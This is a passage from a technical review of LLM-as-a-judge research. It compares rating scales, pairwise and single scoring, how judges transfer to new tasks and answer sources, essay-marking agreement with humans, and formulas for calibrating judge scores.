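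| GPT-5 mini | 91.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.8% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.1% | 15.7% |

Llama 3.1 70B separated right from wrong answers almost as well as Qwen3.7-Plus, but almost all of its scores moved. A judge that ranks answers well on one scale may therefore not use another correctly. The language of the instructions matters too. When GPT-5 mini received them in Korean instead of English, the share of Arena-Hard scores that moved on the 0.74–1.48 scale rose from 28.8 to 53.8 percent, although the answers were still in English.

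### Whether 0 to 5 is the best scale

Kim and colleagues used the 0–5 scale as their reference, so their results show how far other scales depart from it, not which scale is best. Determining the best scale requires human ratings, which Li and colleagues collected from their 12 graduate students on three scales, in random order. Their six language models used the same scales. The 150 items included 25 from each of six benchmarks, covering chat answers, summaries, sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices and factual questions.

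The table compares each item's average human rating with its average model rating, using the intraclass correlation (ICC) and the mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale's length.

| Scale | ICC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but the differences are small. The errors on the best and worst scales differ by 1.1 percent of the scale's length, or about a twentieth of a point on the 0–5 scale. If we treat the ICC like an ordinary correlation, 150 items give a 95 percent interval of about 0.80 to 0.89 around 0.853, so the lead over the 0–100 scale could easily be chance.

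The scale with the highest ICC also varied by task. It was 0–100 for sentence similarity (0.928, against 0.905 on 0–5) and 0–10 for chat answers (0.570, against 0.517). With only 25 items per task, these differences don't establish that each task has its own best scale. When the measured ICC is 0.57 on a sample that small, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

The low result for the 0–10 scale may be due more to the human raters than to the models. The six models agreed with each other slightly better on this scale than on the other two. The ICC between the six women and the models fell only from 0.831 on the 0–5 scale to 0.805 on the 0–10 scale, but for the six men it fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The men also agreed less with each other on the 0–10 scale. With only six men, one or two who used the scale differently could have caused this.

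Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores across the three scales on all items in the six benchmarks. The average ICC was 0.958 for moral choices and 0.949 for toxicity, but only 0.740 for chat answers. Random sampling accounts for some of the inconsistency, and the ICC is also lower when answers differ little in quality. Still, the pattern fits Kim and colleagues' finding that scores for open-ended tasks depend more on the scale.

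The two studies don't support one preferred scale. The first assumes 0–5 as its reference, and in the second it has only a slight advantage. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so their result may not apply to whole-number scores from 0 to 5. Those would probably produce more ties, as the 1–5 scale did in Gondara's experiment. Choosing an ordinary scale and defining its top value is safer than searching for the ideal range. Any change of scale means rechecking every threshold and correction.

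### From single scores to comparisons

A larger change is to ask which of two answers is better instead of asking for a score. *RankJudge* ranks 21 judges both ways, using 100 pairs of conversations. One conversation in each pair has a deliberate flaw. The two are separate discussions of the same document, so the judge can't find the flaw by looking for the one sentence that differs. The judge either sees both conversations and picks the better one, or rates each separately from 1 to 10, with the higher score counted as its choice.

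The two rankings of the judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.809 and a Kendall correlation of 0.660. If there were no ties, the Kendall correlation means that 17 percent of the 210 pairs of judges were in opposite order in the two rankings. The small sample probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because in another test, rankings based on about 65 comparisons per judge correlated above 0.95 with the ranking based on ten times as many. Someone who picks a judge for its success at comparisons may therefore not get the best judge for scoring single answers.

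*RankJudge* describes the scoring format as a test of absolute calibration, but the ranking depends only on which conversation in a pair gets the higher score. The test shows whether a judge can detect a flaw without seeing a better conversation, but not whether the judge's 7 means the same as a person's 7.

*RankJudge* builds each pair of conversations so that the better one is known. *The Coin Flip Judge?* examines a harder case, in which two answers are about equally good and nobody has established which is better. It used 29 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI judges compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores were 9.3 for one model's answers and 9.4 for the other's.

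On average, 13.6 percent of a question's comparisons went against the majority verdict. The median across questions was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but each judge had eight questions where more than 20 percent of verdicts went against the majority. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

One reading is that a comparison creates a difference where there is none. The prompt asks for the better answer, so the judge names one, perhaps because of its length or position. *The Coin Flip Judge?* takes this view, noting that the scores showed no significant difference between the two models. Rewording the comparison prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority winner in 5 of 20 cases.

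The other reading is that a comparison reveals differences that the scores hide. With averages above 9 out of 10, there is little room for a better answer to score higher. The significance test also asks whether one model's answers were better over all 29 questions, so it would find nothing if each model won on different questions. Single scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 within a question. With 50 scores per answer, random variation alone would produce an average difference of about

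0.8 · 0.6 · √(2/50) ≈ 0.10 points

between two answers that the judge rates equally. The observed differences of 0.19 and 0.36 are larger, so the scores, too, seem to contain some preference between the answers.

A judge's preference can be stable without being correct. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, its own answer won most of its comparisons on 21 of 29 questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes this to a bias towards the answer shown first, but also states that the order was random. A random order would mean that the judge favoured its own model's answers. Otherwise, position bias could explain many of the stable verdicts.

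Both readings can be right for different pairs. In the best-of-n experiments and in *PersEvalBench*, an outside reference confirmed that comparisons often identified the better of two answers with equal scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* has no such reference, so it can't show which of its verdicts were right. A practical check is to repeat each comparison in both orders and count unstable verdicts as ties. Greedy decoding can't replace this check, because it can turn a 55 percent preference for one answer into the same verdict every time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it lowered the share of verdicts against the majority to 2.8 percent for one judge and 7.9 percent for the other, without making the answers any easier to tell apart.

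### Judges outside their training format

Early judges with special training had much more trouble when the format changed. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four open judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had been trained on comparisons of paired answers, Prometheus on ratings of single answers, and Auto-J on both. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on pairs for the first three tests, and the correlation with reference ratings of single answers for the last.

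| Judge | JudgeLM test (pairs) | PandaLM test (pairs) | Auto-J test (pairs) | Prometheus test (ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B, comparing | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
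| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus had the highest correlation on ratings, ahead of GPT-4, but did very badly at comparing two answers. GPT-4 did well in both formats. It had an advantage on the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests because their reference labels came from GPT-4, but it also led on the two tests with human labels.

The test sets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their format, so the format isn't the only possible cause of the drop. The two results for Prometheus are a cleaner test because the pairs stayed the same. When Prometheus scored each answer separately and Huang and colleagues compared the scores, its accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6 to 54.2 percent, closing about half of its gap with GPT-4. As with the new read-outs described earlier, Prometheus was better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones than at following an unfamiliar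 request.

Changes to the prompt caused similar failures. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before the verdict, both kept to their original output format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4 to 68.6 percent on its own test. GPT-4 also scored lower with examples, falling from 75.8 to 64.9 percent on the PandaLM test.

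The researchers suggest that training had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. As evidence, they trained an ordinary classifier, which outputs a label and no text, on JudgeLM's data. It reached 82.2 percent accuracy on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as JudgeLM itself, so high accuracy on this familiar test did not require a general ability to follow judging instructions.

### Training on several formats at once

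Auto-J, which was trained on both pairs and single ratings, was the most consistent of the four judges. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *R3*. They trained judges on about 14,000 examples, of which about 78 percent were comparisons of two answers, 16 percent were ratings from 1 to 5, and 6 percent were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a solution is correct. Each example included written criteria and reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that had reached the right verdict.

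After training on all three formats, the R3 judge based on Qwen3 14B improved moderately on most tests. Its accuracy rose from 81.5 to 84.0 percent on the pairs in RM-Bench and from 93.2 to 94.8 percent on yes-or-no questions about science and mathematics. On FeedbackBench, which uses ratings from 1 to 5, its rank correlation with the reference rose from 0.67 to 0.72. Its accuracy fell from 70.2 to 68.5 percent on another yes-or-no test, which covers the faithfulness of summaries.

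The model had been trained on all the formats in these results. Anugraha and colleagues also trained versions of the 14B model on only one format, which lets us check whether learning carries over to another. They trained these versions with a method that updates fewer weights and takes less compute. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Untrained | Ratings only | Pairs only | Yes/no only | All three |
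|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (pairs) | 81.5 | 80.0 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| RewardBench (pairs) | 88.7 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| BBH, reasoning (yes/no) | 91.8 | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics (yes/no) | 93.2 | 93.4 | 94.4 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Training on ratings alone made the model worse at comparisons, by 1.5 points on RM-Bench and 2.7 on RewardBench. Training on yes-or-no questions left its comparisons almost unchanged. Training on pairs transferred best, improving yes-or-no results by 1.2 points on MMLU but lowering them by 0.3 on BBH. The transfer may depend on content, since many of the training pairs were mathematics and programming problems with a right and a wrong solution. If the researchers simply took each format's examples from the full set, the models trained on each format also had very different amounts of training data.

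None of these versions failed as badly on a new format as Prometheus did in 2024. The newer starting model is probably a large part of the reason, since Qwen3 14B handled all the formats well before this training. A good judge can therefore handle a new format even if training on another format did not help.

The reasoning in the training examples also seems to matter more than the mix of formats. Training without the reasoning lowered accuracy by at least 10 points on both benchmarks, to 71.2 percent on RM-Bench and 79.8 percent on BBH. Training with it helped Qwen2.5 7B, an older model with less reasoning ability, far more than it helped Qwen3. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 58.9 to 75.2 percent on RM-Bench and from 59.9 to 81.1 percent on BBH.

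The evidence on ratings is more limited. Anugraha and colleagues report that training on pairs alone improved ratings of how relevant summaries were, which suggests that learning from comparisons transfers to single scores. But they measured only rank correlation, not calibration. FeedbackBench is also the test set of a collection that supplied some of R3's training examples. The training ratings all ran from 1 to 5, so the results don't show how the model would use a scale from 0 to 100.

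In a follow-up, *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained similar judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Their 14B model scored 0.7 to 1.7 points higher than Qwen3 14B without this training on four pairwise comparison tests. On a multilingual safety test, its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 78.4 to 90.2. English instructions and English reasoning still gave the best results, but training narrowed the gap to other languages. The design also allows single ratings, but the main tests cover only comparisons, correct answers and safety labels.

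## Whether judging ability carries over to new tasks

A judge that handles the scale and format well can still make errors because the material is unfamiliar. The subject may be new, as when a model trained on everyday chat assesses legal writing. The answers may come from a new source, such as a stronger language model or a human student. Or the users may judge quality differently, as when an examiner and a chatbot user look for different things in the same mathematics answer.

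Most studies of transfer to new tasks measure how often a judge picks the better of two answers (pairwise accuracy), and a few measure correlation with human ratings. Few measure agreement on an absolute scale, which is the only one of the three that is directly relevant to calibration.

### A new subject: Chinese law

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law, with tasks ranging from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. About 30 language models wrote the answers. Legal annotators wrote marking criteria for each question, and fixed rules or a commercial model scored the answers. An annotator then checked every pair, and the researchers kept only those where the annotator agreed with the automatic scores. The measure is pairwise accuracy, averaged over both orders of presenting the answers.

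The best prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was right on 86.9 percent of pairs, while the best model with special training as a judge or reward model reached 78.3 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law and that strong general-purpose models are the safer choice. But the leading prompted judges are probably all much larger than the trained models, most of which have about 8 billion parameters. Comparing models of the same family and size gives a different picture:

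| Model family and size | Prompted, without judge training | Reward model or judge trained on general data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.7% | 78.1% (Skywork V2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 70.9% (Skywork V2), 67.0% (older Skywork) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% (Skywork V2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.8% | 68.2% (RM-R1) |

In four of these five comparisons, the model with general training as a judge did better on legal answers, and the smallest model gained 15 points. What the models learned from general preferences evidently carried over to law, at least for ranking.

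Training on legal data was not clearly better. The researchers made 39,000 pairs of legal answers, using GPT-5.2 and reference answers to decide which answer in each pair was better. After training on these pairs, a generative reward model based on Qwen3 8B reached 79.0 percent. A scalar reward model with the same base reached 73.0 percent, which was lower than Qwen3 8B without any training as a judge. With the older Qwen2.5 7B as the base, both kinds improved by 5 to 7 points.

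Putting a reference answer in the prompt helped more. It raised Claude's accuracy to 91.8 percent, GPT-5.2's from 80.5 to 88.7 percent, and Qwen3 14B's from 77.8 to 86.1 percent. The gains were largest where the law gives a definite answer. GPT-5.2 improved by 15 points on decisions, such as predicting a criminal sentence. On drafting documents, it improved by only 6 points, and GPT-4o got 3 points worse. Much of the difficulty of judging a new subject therefore seems to come from not knowing the right answer. Asking the judges to write their own criteria first made little difference for most, but lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy by 9 points.

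In a smaller test, ten of the judges each picked one of four answers as the best for questions from two other legal collections. Ranking the judges by the quality of their picks gave almost the same order as the benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.98). But even the best judge raised the average score only from 51.0 to 54.3, and the worst slightly lowered it.

### General judges against metrics built for one task

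Long before reward models became common, researchers built evaluation metrics, which are programs or models that score one kind of text, such as translations. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the two fields do the same job but ignore each other's work, and runs two small experiments to show what they could learn from each other. Both experiments tested prompted language models rather than trained reward models.

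The first experiment measured pairwise accuracy on translations that human evaluators had rated almost equally. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, against the two language models that had the best published results on this test.

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
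| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

Gehrmann emphasises the translations out of English, where the metric was the best of the three on Chinese and one point behind the leader on German. But averaged over all four directions, it scored 68 percent, against GPT-4o's 72 percent. Special training can evidently make up for much of the disadvantage of a smaller model, but these results do not show that general judges are bad at assessing translations.

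In the other experiment, language models had to say whether an article supports what a summary of it states. Gehrmann gave them the instructions that human raters had received, together with 7,793 summaries in several languages. Their correlation with the human verdicts was between 0.42 and 0.50, while a model trained on verdicts from the same collection reached 0.59. (Gehrmann gives no accuracy for that model, so its correlation may come from an earlier publication that used the full test set, which is more than twice as large.)

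A yes-or-no verdict on a single summary is also an absolute judgment, though on a scale with only two levels. The language models matched the human verdict in 70 to 74 percent of cases. Two human raters agreed with each other in 73 percent, so the models did about as well as another rater would have. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other in 89 percent of cases, so they must have differed from the human verdicts in many of the same cases.

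### Answers from newer models

A company may train a judge on answers from today's language models and still use it when better models arrive. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this by dividing language models into two groups. The older, weaker group solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of olympiad-style math problems, and the newer group solved 42 to 50 percent. They trained judges on answers from one group and tested them on both. Each comparison was between a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge could not simply learn to prefer one model's style.

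The table gives position-consistent accuracy on problems that were not in the training data. Guessing would score 25 percent. The trained judges learned to imitate GPT-4o's correct assessments and avoid its incorrect ones.

| Judge | Trained on | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | nothing | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | older answers | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | newer answers | 57.6% | 59.3% |
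| Ministral 8B | nothing | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | older answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | newer answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | nothing | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | older answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| | newer answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Singh and colleagues also tried two other training recipes. With every recipe, judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 3.6 points on average, which the researchers take as a sign that judges are not future-proof. But untrained models also did worse on the newer answers, by 3.5 points on average, so most of the decline probably isn't due to the age of the training data. Newer answers may be harder to judge because a stronger model's mistakes are less obvious.

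Comparing judges with different training gives better evidence of ageing. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on newer answers by 4.1 points on average over all recipes, but lowered accuracy on older answers by 1.1 points. The effect is real but modest, since the judges in the table that were trained on older answers still got 76 to 87 percent of the improvement on newer answers that came from training on newer ones.

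Giving an old judge some extra training on newer answers was not a good substitute for training a new one. On new problems, the extra training recovered about half of the accuracy difference between the old and new judges for Llama, about a sixth for Mistral, and none for Ministral. These figures, from Singh and colleagues, don't support their claim that the extra training nearly closed the gap for two of the three judges.

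New questions reduced accuracy more than new answers did. The Mistral judge trained on newer answers was 81.3 percent accurate on fresh answers to problems from its training set, but 71.1 percent accurate on other problems from the same collection. The untrained model was about equally accurate on both sets (37.7 and 38.0 percent), so the ten-point difference must come from training, perhaps because the judge had learned the solutions to the problems it saw. The other two judges lost about 6 points. A test on familiar questions can therefore make a judge look considerably better than it will be in use, even if all the answers are new.

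### Answers from students

Machine-written answers, old or new, may be a poor guide to how well a judge marks people's work. Mao and colleagues tested this with their collection of exam answers from 16 students to each of 14 problems. For every student answer, they had a language model play a student and write another answer to the same problem. They used models of varying ability so that the answers would vary in quality, and human experts marked both sets in the same way. The AI judges reasoned before giving a mark.

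This experiment measures agreement on an absolute scale. In each cell, the first figure is for students' answers and the second is for machine-written ones. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Judge | Typical error in marks | Exactly the expert's mark | Off by two marks or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.6 / 1.2 | 38% / 58% | 26% / 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.7 / 1.1 | 38% / 68% | 29% / 13% |
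| GPT-5.2 | 2.3 / 1.6 | 34% / 52% | 41% / 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 26% / 37% | 49% / 43% |

Every judge did worse on the students' answers than on the machine-written ones. Two human markers typically differed by 0.4 marks, and no judge came close to that level of agreement on either set. Testing Gemini only on machine-written answers would have overstated its accuracy, because it gave the exact mark for two thirds of them but for little more than a third of the students' answers.

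The machine-written answers contained 328 passages with errors, compared with 278 in the students' answers. Mao and colleagues think the kind of mistake explains the difference in results. They split the faulty passages into steps and, after each step, had a small language model predict how the text would continue. For each next step, they recorded the highest probability the model had given to any token in that step. The average was 0.33 for machine-written mistakes and 0.11 for students' mistakes, so the students' reasoning was much harder to predict.

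This result doesn't establish that surprise causes the marking errors, although a judge may well find it harder to follow reasoning that a language model would not have produced. That would require evidence that, among the students' answers alone, judges mark the more surprising ones less accurately. The researchers ruled out untidy presentation as the main cause by rewriting 72 inaccurately marked answers in a standard format. The marks for 64 of them were still off by two or more.

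Gemini's large errors were often too generous. It was off by two marks or more on 64 students' answers. In 26 of these, the difficulty was judging how serious an error was, and Gemini often gave partial credit that the rubric didn't allow. In 20 others, it tended to overlook gaps in the logic that the examiners had penalised. The rest involved skipped steps or unusual ways of writing out a solution. The mean squared error doesn't separate this generosity from errors that no correction of the scale would remove. Both Gemini and Qwen stayed below 40 percent exact agreement even when the prompt included two marked answers to the same problem as examples.

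### Solving a problem and judging an answer

Language models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, so the judges' errors can't come mainly from a lack of mathematical knowledge. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found a similar discrepancy in pairwise judging. They gave language models questions with known answers, once to solve and once with a right and a wrong answer to choose between. They define the solve-to-judge gap as

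gap = P(wrong verdict, given that the model solved the question).

The gap would be zero for a model that used its own solution perfectly and 50 percent for one that guessed at random. The tested models had gaps of about 15 to 37 percent.

Adding the correct answer to the prompt raised the models' judging accuracy to about 95 percent. Reference answers had a similar effect in law. A model can usually tell which answer matches a reference, but it often fails to produce or use the solution when evaluating someone else's. Luck may also explain part of the gap, because a model can pick the right option on a multiple-choice question without understanding why it is right, and then it has little basis for judging other answers. That may be why Qwen2.5 7B had its largest gap, 44.5 percent, on difficult multiple-choice science questions.

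Sun and colleagues trained this model to write its own solution before giving a verdict. Reinforcement learning gave it half a point for a correct solution and half a point for a correct verdict. For open-ended requests, which have no correct solution, a scalar reward model scored the model's own answer and the two candidates. The model earned the first half point if its answer scored closer to the better candidate than to the worse one. The researchers also tried each half of the reward alone:

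| Reward in training | Solve-to-judge gap | Accuracy on pairs with a correct answer | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.3% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Correct solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Correct verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Rewarding both narrowed the gap by 16.2 percentage points, or a little under half, compared with 6.9 points for rewarding verdicts alone. Practice at solving alone made the model a worse judge. All the measures in the table come from choices between two answers, so they don't show whether a judge that solves the problem first would also give more accurate marks. The results for reasoning judges in the exam study suggest that solving first would not be enough.

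### A different idea of quality

Training a judge to find correct answers can make it worse at predicting what people like. Sun and colleagues also trained their model on mathematics pairs alone. Its accuracy on pairs with a correct answer rose from 56.7 to 62.8 percent, but its accuracy at predicting human preferences between chatbot answers fell from 60.4 to 54.7 percent. The model improved on both measures only when they added human preference data to the training.

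Judges can also fail when quality means choosing the right kind of response. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a test called When2Call, in which an AI system with certain tools receives a request. It can use a tool, answer directly, ask for more information or refuse, and only one of these is right. The judge compares the right response with each of the others and has to pick it whichever order the two appear in, so guessing would again score 25 percent.

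Eight judges trained by other teams scored between 20 and 56 percent. General-purpose models usually did better, with 65 percent for Qwen3 8B, 61 percent for gpt-oss 20B and 76 percent for GPT-5. The two lowest scores, 20 and 24 percent, came from versions of RM-R1, a judge trained to reason about its verdicts. It may have learned to prefer a full answer to a refusal or a question. The results show that doing well on chat and reasoning doesn't guarantee that a judge will do well on a new criterion. They don't prove that training harmed these judges, because they started from different and mostly older language models.

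### Training on many tasks

Xu and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, tried to avoid such failures by training on a wide range of material. They collected 2.5 million examples of five tasks:

- choosing the better of two answers;
- finding errors in the steps of a solution;
- checking an answer against a reference;
- checking an answer without a reference;
- rating a single answer from 1 to 5.

Pairs make up about a third of the examples, and single ratings are the smallest share. The subjects include mathematics, programming, tool use, safety and everyday chat. About 1.4 million examples came from existing collections. The researchers made the rest by inserting errors into correct tool calls, or by having 12 language models answer questions with known solutions and sorting the answers into right and wrong.

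The training method is simple. The model writes four assessments of each example, the researchers keep one that reaches the right verdict, and the model learns from these successes before moving on to the next batch. They applied it to a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and to OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. The larger model improved on all seven main tests:

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
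|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call | pairwise accuracy, both orders | 61.3% | 76.7% |
| ProcessBench | finding faulty steps (F1 score) | 73.9% | 84.4% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | pairwise accuracy, both orders | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| JudgeBench | pairwise accuracy, both orders | 59.4% | 64.3% |
| PPE Correctness | pairwise accuracy | 71.7% | 74.4% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | right/wrong verdicts, with a reference | 83.6% | 85.1% |
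| RM-Bench | pairwise accuracy | 89.9% | 90.5% |

These tests are only partly new to the model, because its training covered all five tasks. The training data also included preference pairs from When2Call's developers, and When2Call is the test with the largest gain. The results are therefore better evidence about new questions than about new kinds of judgment.

Another experiment gives an idea of how much familiar material contributes. The judges had to pick the best of ten solutions by a small Llama model. On MATH, a collection whose training problems had been in the mix, the untrained gpt-oss model achieved 18 percent of the possible improvement over Llama's standard answer, and the trained one 87 percent. On CHAMP, a set of competition problems that is not among the listed training sources, the figures were 22 and 42 percent. Training helped on both, but far more on the familiar collection.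 (CHAMP may also be harder to judge.)

The closest thing to a new task was judging the quality of tests for computer programs. The training data included code, but apparently no comparisons of tests. The trained model's accuracy was 11.7 points higher than gpt-oss 20B's, and further training on 15,000 pairs of programming answers added 10.5 points. So the broad training carried over to some extent, and a small amount of closely related data nearly doubled the gain.

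Xu and colleagues report how closely single ratings correlate with human scores on a 1-to-5 scale for two collections of chat answers. The larger model reached 0.65 and 0.62, compared with 0.69 and 0.65 for GPT-4o. They give no figures for the models before training, so it is unclear whether the training helped.

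## Zero-shot scores against human grades, and what a few labelled examples add

Most tests of transfer measure only whether a model can pick the better of two answers. Student essays allow a stricter test because large public collections include human marks on a fixed scale. Two studies from 2026 compared language models' marks with these human marks, then used a small set of marked essays to correct the models.

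### Zero-shot marks for 1,000 essays

Rangel and Davalos drew 1,000 essays at random from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. They gave 18 open models the official rubric and one essay at a time, and asked for a whole-number score from 1 to 6. QWK with human grades ranged from 0.268 for gpt-oss-20b to 0.604 for GLM-5.2, compared with 0.745 between two human raters. The usual minimum for automated scoring in real tests is 0.70.

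Larger models weren't reliably better. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, reached 0.578, close to the result for GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion. The largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and reached only 0.472.

The models gave the exact human mark on 36 to 49 percent of the essays and came within one point on 82 to 95 percent. Most human marks lie in the middle of the scale, so a program that gave every essay a 3 would fall within both ranges, with 37 percent exactly right and 85 percent within one point.

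The models also stayed too close to the middle: 97 percent of their marks were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 percent of the human marks. The models' average mark of 4.00 for essays that people marked 6 is based on only ten essays. Essay length correlated less with the models' marks (a rank correlation of 0.42) than with the human marks (0.73). The typical model marked the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

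Some commercial models did better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.734, about the same as a second human rater. But Rangel and Davalos ran the commercial models on only 50 essays, and the 95 percent interval for Fable is 0.59 to 0.85. The best open model reached 0.610 on the same essays, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.76. Fable is probably better than the best open model, but the sample is too small to show whether it matches a human rater.

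### Equal correlations, different levels

Two judges can rank essays equally well and still mark at very different levels. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance, then measured this with 12 models from four providers. Each model marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays from an older ASAP collection.

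On the Brazilian essays, every model's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average marks spanned 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B's average was 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 189 points below it. Their correlations were 0.50 and 0.53, so a school that chose between them by correlation alone would not see this difference.

Two trained human raters marked each English essay. Their averages differed by about 1 percent of the scale, while the eleven models' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent, depending on the essay set. Eleven averages naturally span a wider range than two, but the standard deviation, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the models as for the human raters.

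A new version of a model can change the level too. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and all five shifts were larger than chance would explain:

| Change of model | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

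The shifts go in different directions, even within the Sonnet series, so a user can't predict the next one. The hosting software may also partly cause them, because all the models ran on one company's servers.

The level also depends on the rubric. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five partial marks, the models' levels shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. A correction fitted with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same essays and model.

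### Formulas for correcting a score

An anchor set makes it possible to fit a correction. Let j be the judge's score and ĥ the corrected score, which should be close to the human score h. The simplest correction adds a constant:

ĥ = j + average of (h − j) over the anchors.

A linear correction also changes the spacing between scores:

ĥ = α + βj.

The line with the smallest squared error has the slope

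β = ρ · (standard deviation of h) / (standard deviation of j),

where ρ is the correlation between the two. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits this line with a Bayesian method, which starts from the assumption that α is probably near 0 and β near 1, and gives a 95 percent interval for each corrected score. The paper reads a slope far below 1 as a sign that the judge compresses the scale, but the formula implies the opposite. A judge that orders answers perfectly but uses a quarter of the human spread needs a slope of 4. A slope below 1 means that the judge's scores differ by more than its correlation with people justifies.

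A straight line suits scores that have fixed limits, but a scalar reward has none. A logistic curve can squeeze such a score q into a scale from 1 to 5:

ĥ = 1 + 4σ(aq + b).

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used this formula for human judgments of art. Fifteen experts, five per category, rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons (0.795, where 1 is complete agreement) than on ratings (0.697), but comparisons alone gave no scale. The researchers therefore used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors, and fitted a and b to them. The same method could give a reward model's scores a scale, but one pair of values for a and b can't remove a constant that differs from prompt to prompt.

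Cut-points turn a continuous score s into whole marks. For marks from 1 to 6, five cut-points c₁ to c₅ are enough:

ĥ = 1 + number of cut-points below s.

Quantile matching gives each judge score the human score with the same rank in its own distribution:

ĥ = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)),

where F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human score that has the same share at or below it. If 30 percent of the judge's scores are 6 or lower and 30 percent of the human scores are 4 or lower, a 6 becomes a 4. The formula uses only the two distributions and ignores which human score belongs to which answer. A judge that scored answers at random would therefore end up with the human distribution and still be useless.

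### What 10 to 100 anchors recover

Sunkavalli tested several of these corrections on the Brazilian essays in an exploratory analysis that was not fixed in advance. The table gives the typical error on non-anchor essays, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Anchors | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 191 |
| constant | 10 | 167 |
| constant | 30 | 162 |
| constant | 100 | 160 |
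| linear | 100 | 154 |
| quantile matching | 100 | 178 |

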